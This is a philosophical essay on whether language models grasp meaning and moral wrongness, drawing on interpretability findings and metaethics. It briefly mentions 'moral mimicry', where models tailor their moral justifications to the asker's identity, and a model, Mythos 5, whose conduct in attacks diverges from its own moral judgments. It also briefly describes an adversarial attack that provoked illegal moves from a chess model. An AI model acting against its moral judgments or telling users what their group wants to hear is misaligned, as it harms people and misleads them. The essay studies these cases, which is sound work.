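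The second condition comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain content by biological function. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. A function also makes error possible, which a mere correlation, however weak, does not. A heart that stops pumping is failing to perform its function.

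In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière apply both conditions to language models. People's experience of the world shapes what they write, so text carries indirect information about the world, as books do about ancient cities. Developers then fine-tune models for factual accuracy. The internal states that survive this training do so partly because their information about the world helps the model give true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière say more tentatively that next-token prediction alone may be enough in some cases, most plausibly board games. Søgaard classifies their view as "chatbots are special", which doesn't allow for that possibility.

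Their caution about next-token prediction seems justified. A state that tracked Paris would help a model predict text about Paris, but so would a state that tracked what people write about Paris. The two differ where people are often wrong, and in those cases pretraining rewards the model for predicting the mistake. In Othello they hardly differ, because every game in the synthetic training data follows the rules. Fine-tuning for accuracy does favour the truth over common mistakes, although human raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

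Søgaard's main objection is that, on this view, some copies of a model could understand language while other, identical copies did not. Suppose a base model is already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning changes none of its parameters. The chatbot is then identical to the base model, yet only the chatbot's states would refer to anything, and the same would be true of copies of each. Søgaard finds this absurd, but externalists regularly accept such results. For example, a perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, because it did not come from the mint. Søgaard's own position seems to have the same consequence, since it also lets outside causes contribute to reference.

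Another worry is that the conditions are too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the post, points out that engineers also choose an ordinary industrial controller's internal states because those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that a simple controller has a very thin kind of content, since they say that having content does not require understanding, consciousness or a mind. This makes their conclusion easier to defend, but it also does less to answer people who doubt that language models understand.

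Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the approach altogether. Cojocariu sees grounding as something living organisms achieve through encounters with a world that matters to them, and argues that language coordinates with this connection but cannot create it. If so, no training history would be enough to ground a language model's words. But this view adds a requirement to the definition of meaning, and its defenders need to show that the requirement explains something about language that information and function do not.

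### When does a state represent something?

Any of these theories must distinguish representation from correlation. A model that predicts well will almost inevitably contain variables that correlate with whatever produced its data, as Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge, so finding such a variable does not show that the model uses it to represent anything. In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for a model's activations to represent a property of its input. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

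The Othello board meets all three. Probes recover far more of it than simple descriptions of the moves do, and editing it changes the model's choice of move. An edited board also misrepresents the real game and leads to moves that the real position does not allow. Critics may object that the experimenter creates this error, so a better example would be a mistake that a model made by itself because its board was wrong. Balogh and Jelasity's attack on a chess model may have produced such mistakes. About a fifth of the illegal moves it provoked were legal on the board that the probe decoded, as they would be if the model had lost track of a piece and moved accordingly.

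However, meeting Harding's conditions does not show that the board is *about* anything outside the text. The list of moves determines the position, so the position is also a complicated property of the list. Beckmann and Queloz repeat a story by Kenneth Li, lead author of the original Othello study, about a crow that listens to two friends calling out their moves and lays out the position in seeds on a windowsill. If someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that fits the new arrangement. The story is persuasive partly because there is a real board in the room. A program generated the synthetic games that Othello-GPT learned from, and no one ever played them. This may not matter for a game, which is defined by its rules, not its discs, but it makes Othello a poor guide to whether a model's "coconut" is about coconuts.

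The truth directions meet Harding's conditions for simple statements. They carry information that is not evident from the wording, and interventions on them can make a model label a false statement as true. Whether they amount to beliefs is a harder question, and some defences of language models depend on the answer. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that models can know about the world without direct contact with it, because people too build most of their knowledge on earlier knowledge. But they define knowledge as justified true belief, so a model must have beliefs to know anything.

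In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for judging whether an internal state represents a model's beliefs. They meant the four to be considered together, since a state can do well on one and still not be a belief.

| Standard | What it asks for | How the truth directions do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | Well on simple facts |
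| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together logically, so that a statement and its negation get opposite ones | Well in the middle layers, badly in some early ones |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | Well between kinds of simple fact, badly on longer counts |
| Use | The model's output depends on it | Clearly when the model judges a statement, hardly at all when it recalls a fact |

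One standard is not enough. For example, a probe that tracked Alice's opinions instead of the truth could satisfy Burns and colleagues' formula for coherence. Together, the results support the view that models have something like beliefs about simple facts, at least when asked to judge them, but not that a model consults a single internal record of its beliefs whenever it writes.

### Degrees of understanding

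Beckmann and Queloz ask instead about understanding, which they define as grasping how things are connected. They describe three levels of it. A model has *conceptual* understanding when it connects different descriptions of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding when it connects concepts into facts, or keeps track of changing facts such as the state of the Othello board. It has *principled* understanding when it finds a rule that unifies many facts.

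Their main example of a rule is a small transformer that Nanda and other colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which becomes 126 − 113 = 13. At first the network memorised the sums it was shown and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to almost 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle, and combined the rotations with identities such as

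cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For inputs a and b, it scored each possible answer c by roughly

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k takes five values. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A single circle would score the neighbouring answers almost as highly, but combining circles that turn at different speeds makes the correct one stand out.

The modular arithmetic result is hard to dismiss as memorisation, and conceptual role works best as a theory of meaning in this case. Modular arithmetic consists entirely of relations between numbers, so a network that has captured those relations has arguably captured everything there is to understand. The same argument doesn't extend to coconuts, which have a colour and a weight regardless of what anyone writes about them.

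Bender and Koller could accept all three levels and still deny that the model has meaning in their sense. But "form without meaning" would then describe a system that recognises the same thing under different descriptions, tracks changes and discovers general rules, which is much more than most people take the phrase to allow. Beckmann and Queloz add that these mechanisms exist alongside shallow shortcuts in the same model, so it may understand one problem and rely on a shortcut for the next.

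### What about communicative intent?

Bender and Koller define meaning by what a speaker intends to communicate, and none of these theories fully accounts for that intent. Piantadosi and Hill come closest. They distinguish a semantic sense of intent, in which a sentence expresses an internal representation, from a pragmatic sense, in which the speaker plans to achieve something by saying it. They argue that models have the semantic kind, because a language model converts internal states into words, and that large models probably also plan in some implicit way. Later research by Anthropic, cited by Beckmann and Queloz, gives the claim about planning some support. It identified circuits in Claude models for planning the structure of a poem.

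Planning a poem is different from trying to tell someone something. On the philosopher Paul Grice's analysis, speakers mean something when they intend to affect an audience partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. A world model could give a language model something to communicate about, but not a reason to communicate. Post-training may come closer to providing one, because it rewards answers for their effect on a reader. Whether this produces an intention or only behaviour that looks like one is still open, and depends on what intentions require. Mandelkern and Linzen list consciousness, a model of other minds and goals of one's own among the possible requirements.

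### Models that learn from more than text

In the polemical blog post *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges accepts both premises of the definitional claim but argues that it no longer applies to the systems people use. Gyges points out that developers have trained leading models since GPT-4 on images as well as text, and now also train them on whether their code runs, their proofs are valid and people like their answers. Bender and Koller had allowed that such data could supply meaning to the extent that it carries a speaker's intent, so Gyges concludes that current models have access to meaning by Bender and Koller's own standard.

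Gyges overstates how universal this is. DeepSeek's R1, a leading model of early 2025, worked only with text, although its training did reward correct answers and working code. But the general point is right. If the parrots paper's argument covers only systems trained to predict strings, it does not apply to most current assistants, and its defenders need a new argument to extend it to them.

But more kinds of data do not settle the matter by themselves. Searle considered a version of the Chinese Room with a camera and a robot body, and replied that the camera's signals would just be more symbols to the person inside. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that receives images might represent only patterns of pixels, and a language model that sends commands to a separate robot controller gains no new connection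 to the world. They give more weight to training that links perception, action and success, as in Google's Gemini Robotics. Some of that system's internal states survive training because they help it choose actions that have the right effect on the world.

Bender and Koller's condition about intent also still applies. A photograph's caption is some evidence of intent, because someone chose to say it about the scene. A passing unit test shows that a program works, but it is much weaker evidence of what anyone meant to communicate.

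Anyone who gives this reply concedes the definitional claim for text-only models. If meaning arrived with images and feedback, then models without them had none, however accurate their internal maps and boards. Gyges avoids the concession by arguing separately that text-only models also learn about the world, and that Bender and Koller's conclusion is circular because they define meaning as something that text lacks. The charge is only partly fair. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation to something outside language, but the claim that a learner could never infer that relation from text goes beyond the definition and needs its own defence.

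The concession matters because much of the interpretability evidence comes from models that learned only from text, such as Othello-GPT, which saw only moves, and the Llama-2 base models in which Gurnee and Tegmark found representations of places and dates. Anyone who relies on images and feedback to explain how current models have meaning cannot also cite those findings as examples of it. Citing them that way requires rejecting a premise of the definitional claim, as defenders of the theories of conceptual role, matching structure, community and function all try to do.

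## Is representing what people call wrong the same as understanding that it is wrong?

We can compare a model's representation of coconuts with actual coconuts, whichever theory of meaning is right. Cities have locations too, so a probe that puts Lyon in Spain is mistaken whatever anyone thinks. A representation of wrongness is harder to check because philosophers disagree about what standard to check it against, or whether any such standard exists. In practice, researchers check it against people's answers to moral questions.

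### What would count as getting it right?

In a hypothetical town, nearly everyone approves of beating servants. A model trained on the town's letters and newspapers has a direction in its activations that classifies these beatings as acceptable. The main theories of what moral statements do imply different assessments of the model.

| View | What "beating servants is wrong" does | Verdict on the model |
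|---|---|---|
| Realism | States a fact that is largely independent of opinion | Mistaken, like the townspeople |
| Relativism | States what some group's standards forbid | Right about the town's standards, possibly wrong by another group's |
| Expressivism | Expresses disapproval of the beatings | Depends on whether the model has anything like an attitude to them |

For a moral realist, people's labels are fallible evidence of moral facts, like travellers' reports of where a city lies. For a relativist, labels from members of the relevant community are close to being the standard, although people can misapply their own standards. An expressivist can still call a community's view mistaken, but doing so expresses an attitude rather than reporting a fact. The philosopher J. L. Mackie held that people who make moral judgments are claiming to state objective facts, and that all such claims are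 false. If he was right, a moral probe can find only what people believe.

*Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, by Dogkas, applies these views to language models. Richard Boyd's version of realism requires moral facts to regulate a judge's thinking, and Dogkas argues that they cannot regulate a model that only manipulates symbols. This argument relies on Searle's Chinese Room and the parrots paper, so it has the same problems they do. Boyd also holds that moral facts are a kind of natural fact. If they include facts about suffering, for example, people notice and write about those facts, so text carries indirect information about them, as it does about longitude.

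Dogkas concludes that a model's moral output expresses the statistical average of the attitudes in its training data, and calls this "mechanical expressivism". The name seems mistaken, because expressivists think that people who call an act wrong express their own attitudes, and Dogkas denies that models have any. Passing on other people's attitudes is closer to reporting them, a use of moral words that the philosopher R. M. Hare described in 1952.

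### "Wrong" in inverted commas

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare separated descriptive meaning, which depends on the facts that make a word apply, from prescriptive meaning, which guides action. In his view, "You ought to return the money" entails the command "Return the money", so anyone who sincerely accepts it wants the money returned. Anyone who sincerely accepts that they themselves ought to return it intends to do so, if they can.

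A speaker can use a moral word without prescribing anything. *Logic Fact and representation*, a study of Hare's philosophy, quotes his example "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos". The speaker may mean only that certain people's standards require the visit. Hare called this an "inverted commas" use, as if the speaker had put quotation marks around "ought". "Wrong" also has a descriptive sense, in which certain people call the act wrong, and a committed sense, in which the speaker is against it. A criminal who knows exactly what the court condemns and why may tell the judge that his crime was "wrong" and mean it only in the descriptive sense, hoping for a shorter sentence.

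A probe trained on human labels tests whether a model represents what people call wrong, because that is what the labels record. Suppose people label 1,000 acts for a test set and are mistaken about 30 of them. A probe that perfectly tracked people's opinions would score 100% by repeating their mistakes, while one that perfectly tracked wrongness would score 97%. If people were right about every act, both probes would score 100%, and their scores would not show which one tracked wrongness.

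All the moral-direction studies have this limitation, whether their labels came from students in Darmstadt, readers of Reddit posts or the language model that wrote the sentences. Talat and colleagues made a similar complaint when they charged Delphi with a category error, saying that it confused describing norms with prescribing them. Evidence for the committed sense must come from something other than agreement with the labels, such as an effect on the model's choices.

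Yu and colleagues cite research on "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. This behaviour fits the descriptive sense well, because someone could do the same by knowing several communities' standards without holding any of them.

Base models may not use moral words even in the descriptive sense, to report what people condemn. Hare later discussed actors, who can say "It is raining" on stage without claiming that it is. A base model that continues a sermon against greed is more like an actor speaking a preacher's lines. It isn't reporting that preachers condemn greed, and it needn't be condemning greed itself. Post-training gives the model one main character to play, but doesn't settle whether the model is committed to what that character says.

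### The amoralist

Hare's view is a form of motivational internalism, the thesis that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must be at least slightly motivated to avoid it. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues) gives the example of someone who says that eating meat is wrong but shows no inclination to avoid it. We would probably doubt that person's sincerity. Michael Smith argues that internalism also explains why motives change with judgments. If a protester outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect that person to stop protesting.

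Externalists reply that moral judgment moves people only when they also have a suitable desire, such as sympathy or a wish to be moral. Their usual counterexample is the amoralist, who makes moral judgments competently but doesn't care about them. Most internalists say such a person is impossible, and that apparent amoralists either lack moral concepts or use moral words only to report what other people call right or wrong. Externalists answer that we can easily imagine a genuine amoralist.

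The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes several weaker forms of internalism that philosophers developed in response. They imply different conclusions about a model that classifies every act correctly but is never motivated by the result.

| View | What it implies about the unmoved model |
|---|---|
| Strict internalism | It makes no moral judgments |
| Smith's version, limited to practically rational agents | It could make moral judgments, but would then be irrational |
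| Communal internalism | It could make them if it belongs to a community that such judgments usually move |
| Externalism | It could make them and understand them fully, but lacks the desire to act on them |

The communal version of internalism depends on whether a model can belong to a human community, a question Mandelkern and Linzen left open when they asked whether a model's words refer to things. Externalism should worry developers most, because it allows a model to understand that an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

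No real model is clearly an amoralist. Internalism requires only that a moral judgment come with some motivation, which other motives can outweigh. In the simple model of Mythos 5's attacks, this means only that harm must count for more than zero, so the gap between Mythos 5's judgments and its conduct does not make it an amoralist.

Evidence about people hasn't settled the dispute. Adina Roskies argued that patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, at the front of the brain, are real amoralists. They reason normally about moral questions but often fail to act accordingly, and they lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged material. Critics have replied that these patients lack moral concepts, that they use moral words only to report what others call wrong, or that they are motivated after all. Researchers could give the same explanations of a model that judges well and behaves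 badly. Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, found that ordinary people's intuitions gave surprisingly little support to the best-known versions of internalism. This weakens the argument that a model doesn't understand wrongness if it isn't moved by it.

Internalism also affects what a probe should look for. Many expressivists argue as follows:

1. Anyone who sincerely judges an act right is motivated to some extent to do it.
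2. Beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone.
3. So moral judgments are not beliefs.

If this is correct, a moral judgment in a model would be a state that pushes the model towards or away from an action. Researchers would have to find that state through its effects on choices, rather than by looking for a "truth direction" for ethics, such as the one Ying and colleagues tested. Realists must reject one of the premises or show that the premises are compatible with moral belief, and different realists have tried each.

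Work on AI often treats judgment and motivation as separate skills, which fits externalism better. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a classification of model abilities, lists "moral judgment" separately from "moral motivation", which it tests by checking whether a model stands by its judgments under stress. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, distinguishes recognising and understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them, and says that his research group has mostly studied the former.

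In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listeners and that language models do not, which casts doubt on the models' grasp of meaning. This argument applies to all speech, including moral speech. If meaning always required such care, we would have no more reason to doubt that a model understands "wrong" than that it understands "coconut".

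### What text can teach about morality

People learn much of their morality through language. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) gives the example of a child learning what "fairness" means. The child picks up norms of behaviour, learns to connect effort with reward, and gradually attaches these ideas to the word. Pock and colleagues argue that values are "social objects", which exist only through a society's history of using and disputing them. Text records much of that history, so they conclude that a model trained on enough of it already grasps morality "in concept", before any post-training. They add that the text must represent the society faithfully, which it often does not. For example, cultures with strong oral traditions may barely appear in it.

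This argument is good if relativism is true, because the text then records the practices that make moral statements correct. It is weaker if realism is true. Pock and colleagues imagine a model that approves of "helping a friend spread fake news" and suggest that we might read this as evidence of a moral system that exists in society rather than immediately call it an error. But if every verdict that reflects some part of society counts as grasping morality, it is hard to see what would count as a moral mistake. Pock and colleagues also recommend such models as tools for describing human values, which requires understanding morality only in the descriptive sense.

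People also defer to others about morality. Someone might accept that a medical procedure is wrong because a trusted religious teacher said so, without being able to explain why. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough for understanding. Alison Hills holds that moral understanding is the ability to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, calls this too narrow and argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. A current language model does better by Hills's standard than a person who only defers, at least on the surface, because it explains and draws conclusions fluently. Sliwa's standard is harder to apply to a model because it requires deciding whether a model knows anything.

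The strongest reason to expect more than word association comes from prediction. Two acts cannot differ in wrongness unless they also differ in some other way, such as who was hurt or what somebody had promised. People's verdicts on new cases depend on such features too, so a model that predicts those verdicts well probably has to track them, much as Othello-GPT had to track the discs. As a toy example, suppose that people's condemnation of an act follows

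condemnation = a × harm + b × broken promise + c × outsider

where "outsider" is 1 if the person who acted belongs to an unpopular group and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts condemnation accurately must learn a and b, which concern features that plausibly do make acts wrong. But it must learn c as well, because prediction rewards it for reproducing prejudice.

The training text also contains arguments against prejudice, so a model could learn that c should be zero even while predicting that people will act as if it weren't. Lazar asks why models learn good moral reasoning when so much of the reasoning in their training data is bad, and how much post-training contributes. He thinks today's systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". He adds that a morally competent system without feelings might be a counterexample to sentimentalism, which bases moral judgment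 on emotion. But if the system's moral judgments depended on internal states that work like emotions, that might support sentimentalism.

### Separating the model's assessment from common opinion

Agreement with people is a poor test of whether a model understands more than what people call wrong. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports a study in which 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o above that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. A model could get such ratings by learning what readers approve of.

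A better test would include acts on which the model's own assessment differs from common opinion. Researchers could ask a model what most people in a country would say about several hundred acts and, separately, what it concludes after weighing the reasons. They would train a probe on the acts for which the two answers match and test it on the rest. A probe that had learned common opinion would rank the test acts in the opposite order from the model's own assessments, as with truth and lies in Jayabahu's game. None of the moral-direction studies made this comparison.

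Disagreeing with the majority would not be enough to show that a model understands that something is wrong. Schramowski and colleagues' BERT gave eating meat a low score, but it also scored helping old people barely above neutral, so unreliable word associations are a more likely explanation than moral insight, even if a vegetarian would agree with the low score. A modern assistant's assessment could also be the opinion of a smaller group, such as its developers. Researchers would need to check whether the model keeps its assessment when the person asking seems to disagree, and whether steering along the direction changes its choices as well as its verdicts.

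### New cases and better reasons

Test results are also hard to interpret when the wording is familiar, because the model's training data may include many discussions of similar cases. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* distinguishes moral performance, producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them because of morally relevant considerations. It describes one obstacle, the "facsimile problem", in which a good answer may only imitate moral reasoning.

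*Discerning What Matters* (2025) tested something closer to competence. It compared six leading models with non-experts and professional philosophers on five skills: finding the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, linking them to reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and noticing when information is missing. One experiment used standard ethical vignettes, and another used new scenarios without morally loaded wording. *Language Model Moral Competence*, from Lazar's research group MINT, reports that several models did worse than people on the new scenarios. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance dropped sharply. This suggests that some of the models' apparent skill depended on wording that made the morally relevant features obvious. However, the models date from early 2025, and Lazar's more favourable assessment concerns much stronger ones.

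A model that understands why acts are wrong should also change its verdict for good reasons and keep it otherwise. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models on two sets of moral scenarios. Inducing positive emotions made the models judge acts more acceptable, and inducing negative ones made them judge acts less acceptable. This reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts, though more capable models were less susceptible. The result counts against the models only if the emotion was irrelevant to whether the act was wrong, but a mood is rarely a good reason to change a moral verdict. Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas tested whether models change their verdicts for good reasons, since they added circumstances that plausibly do matter.

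Researchers could combine the two by giving a model a good argument and a bad one for the same conclusion, matched for length, tone and confidence:

sensitivity to reasons = shift after the good argument − shift after the bad one

Suppose the log-odds of the verdict move by 1.5 after a good argument. If they move by 1.4 after a bad one, the model is mostly responding to pressure. If they move by only 0.2, it is responding to something in the argument. Someone has to decide which arguments are good, but they can do so without settling whether moral realism is true. They could count an argument as good if the verdict really conflicts with a principle affirmed in the model's earlier answers, and as bad if the alleged conflict doesn't exist. Lazar takes a similar approach to measurement and does not assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers.

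Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets a higher standard. For a system to have an ethics of its own, it must derive its own principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu contrasts Deep Blue, which relied on brute-force search and human-designed rules to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with AlphaGo, which found new Go strategies that professionals went on to study. Lu thinks we would have similar grounds for crediting a system with its own morality if it handled new cases in new ways and people could learn from it.

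Lu argues that current language models don't reason morally because they produce moral judgments by predicting the next token and cannot derive their own principles. The point about prediction proves little, because Lu credits AlphaGo with insight while also saying that it chooses whichever move it calculates is most likely to win. A more serious weakness in the comparison is that AlphaGo's strange moves counted as insights because they won games. If a model reached a moral conclusion that nobody had considered, no final score would show whether it had discovered something or made a mistake.
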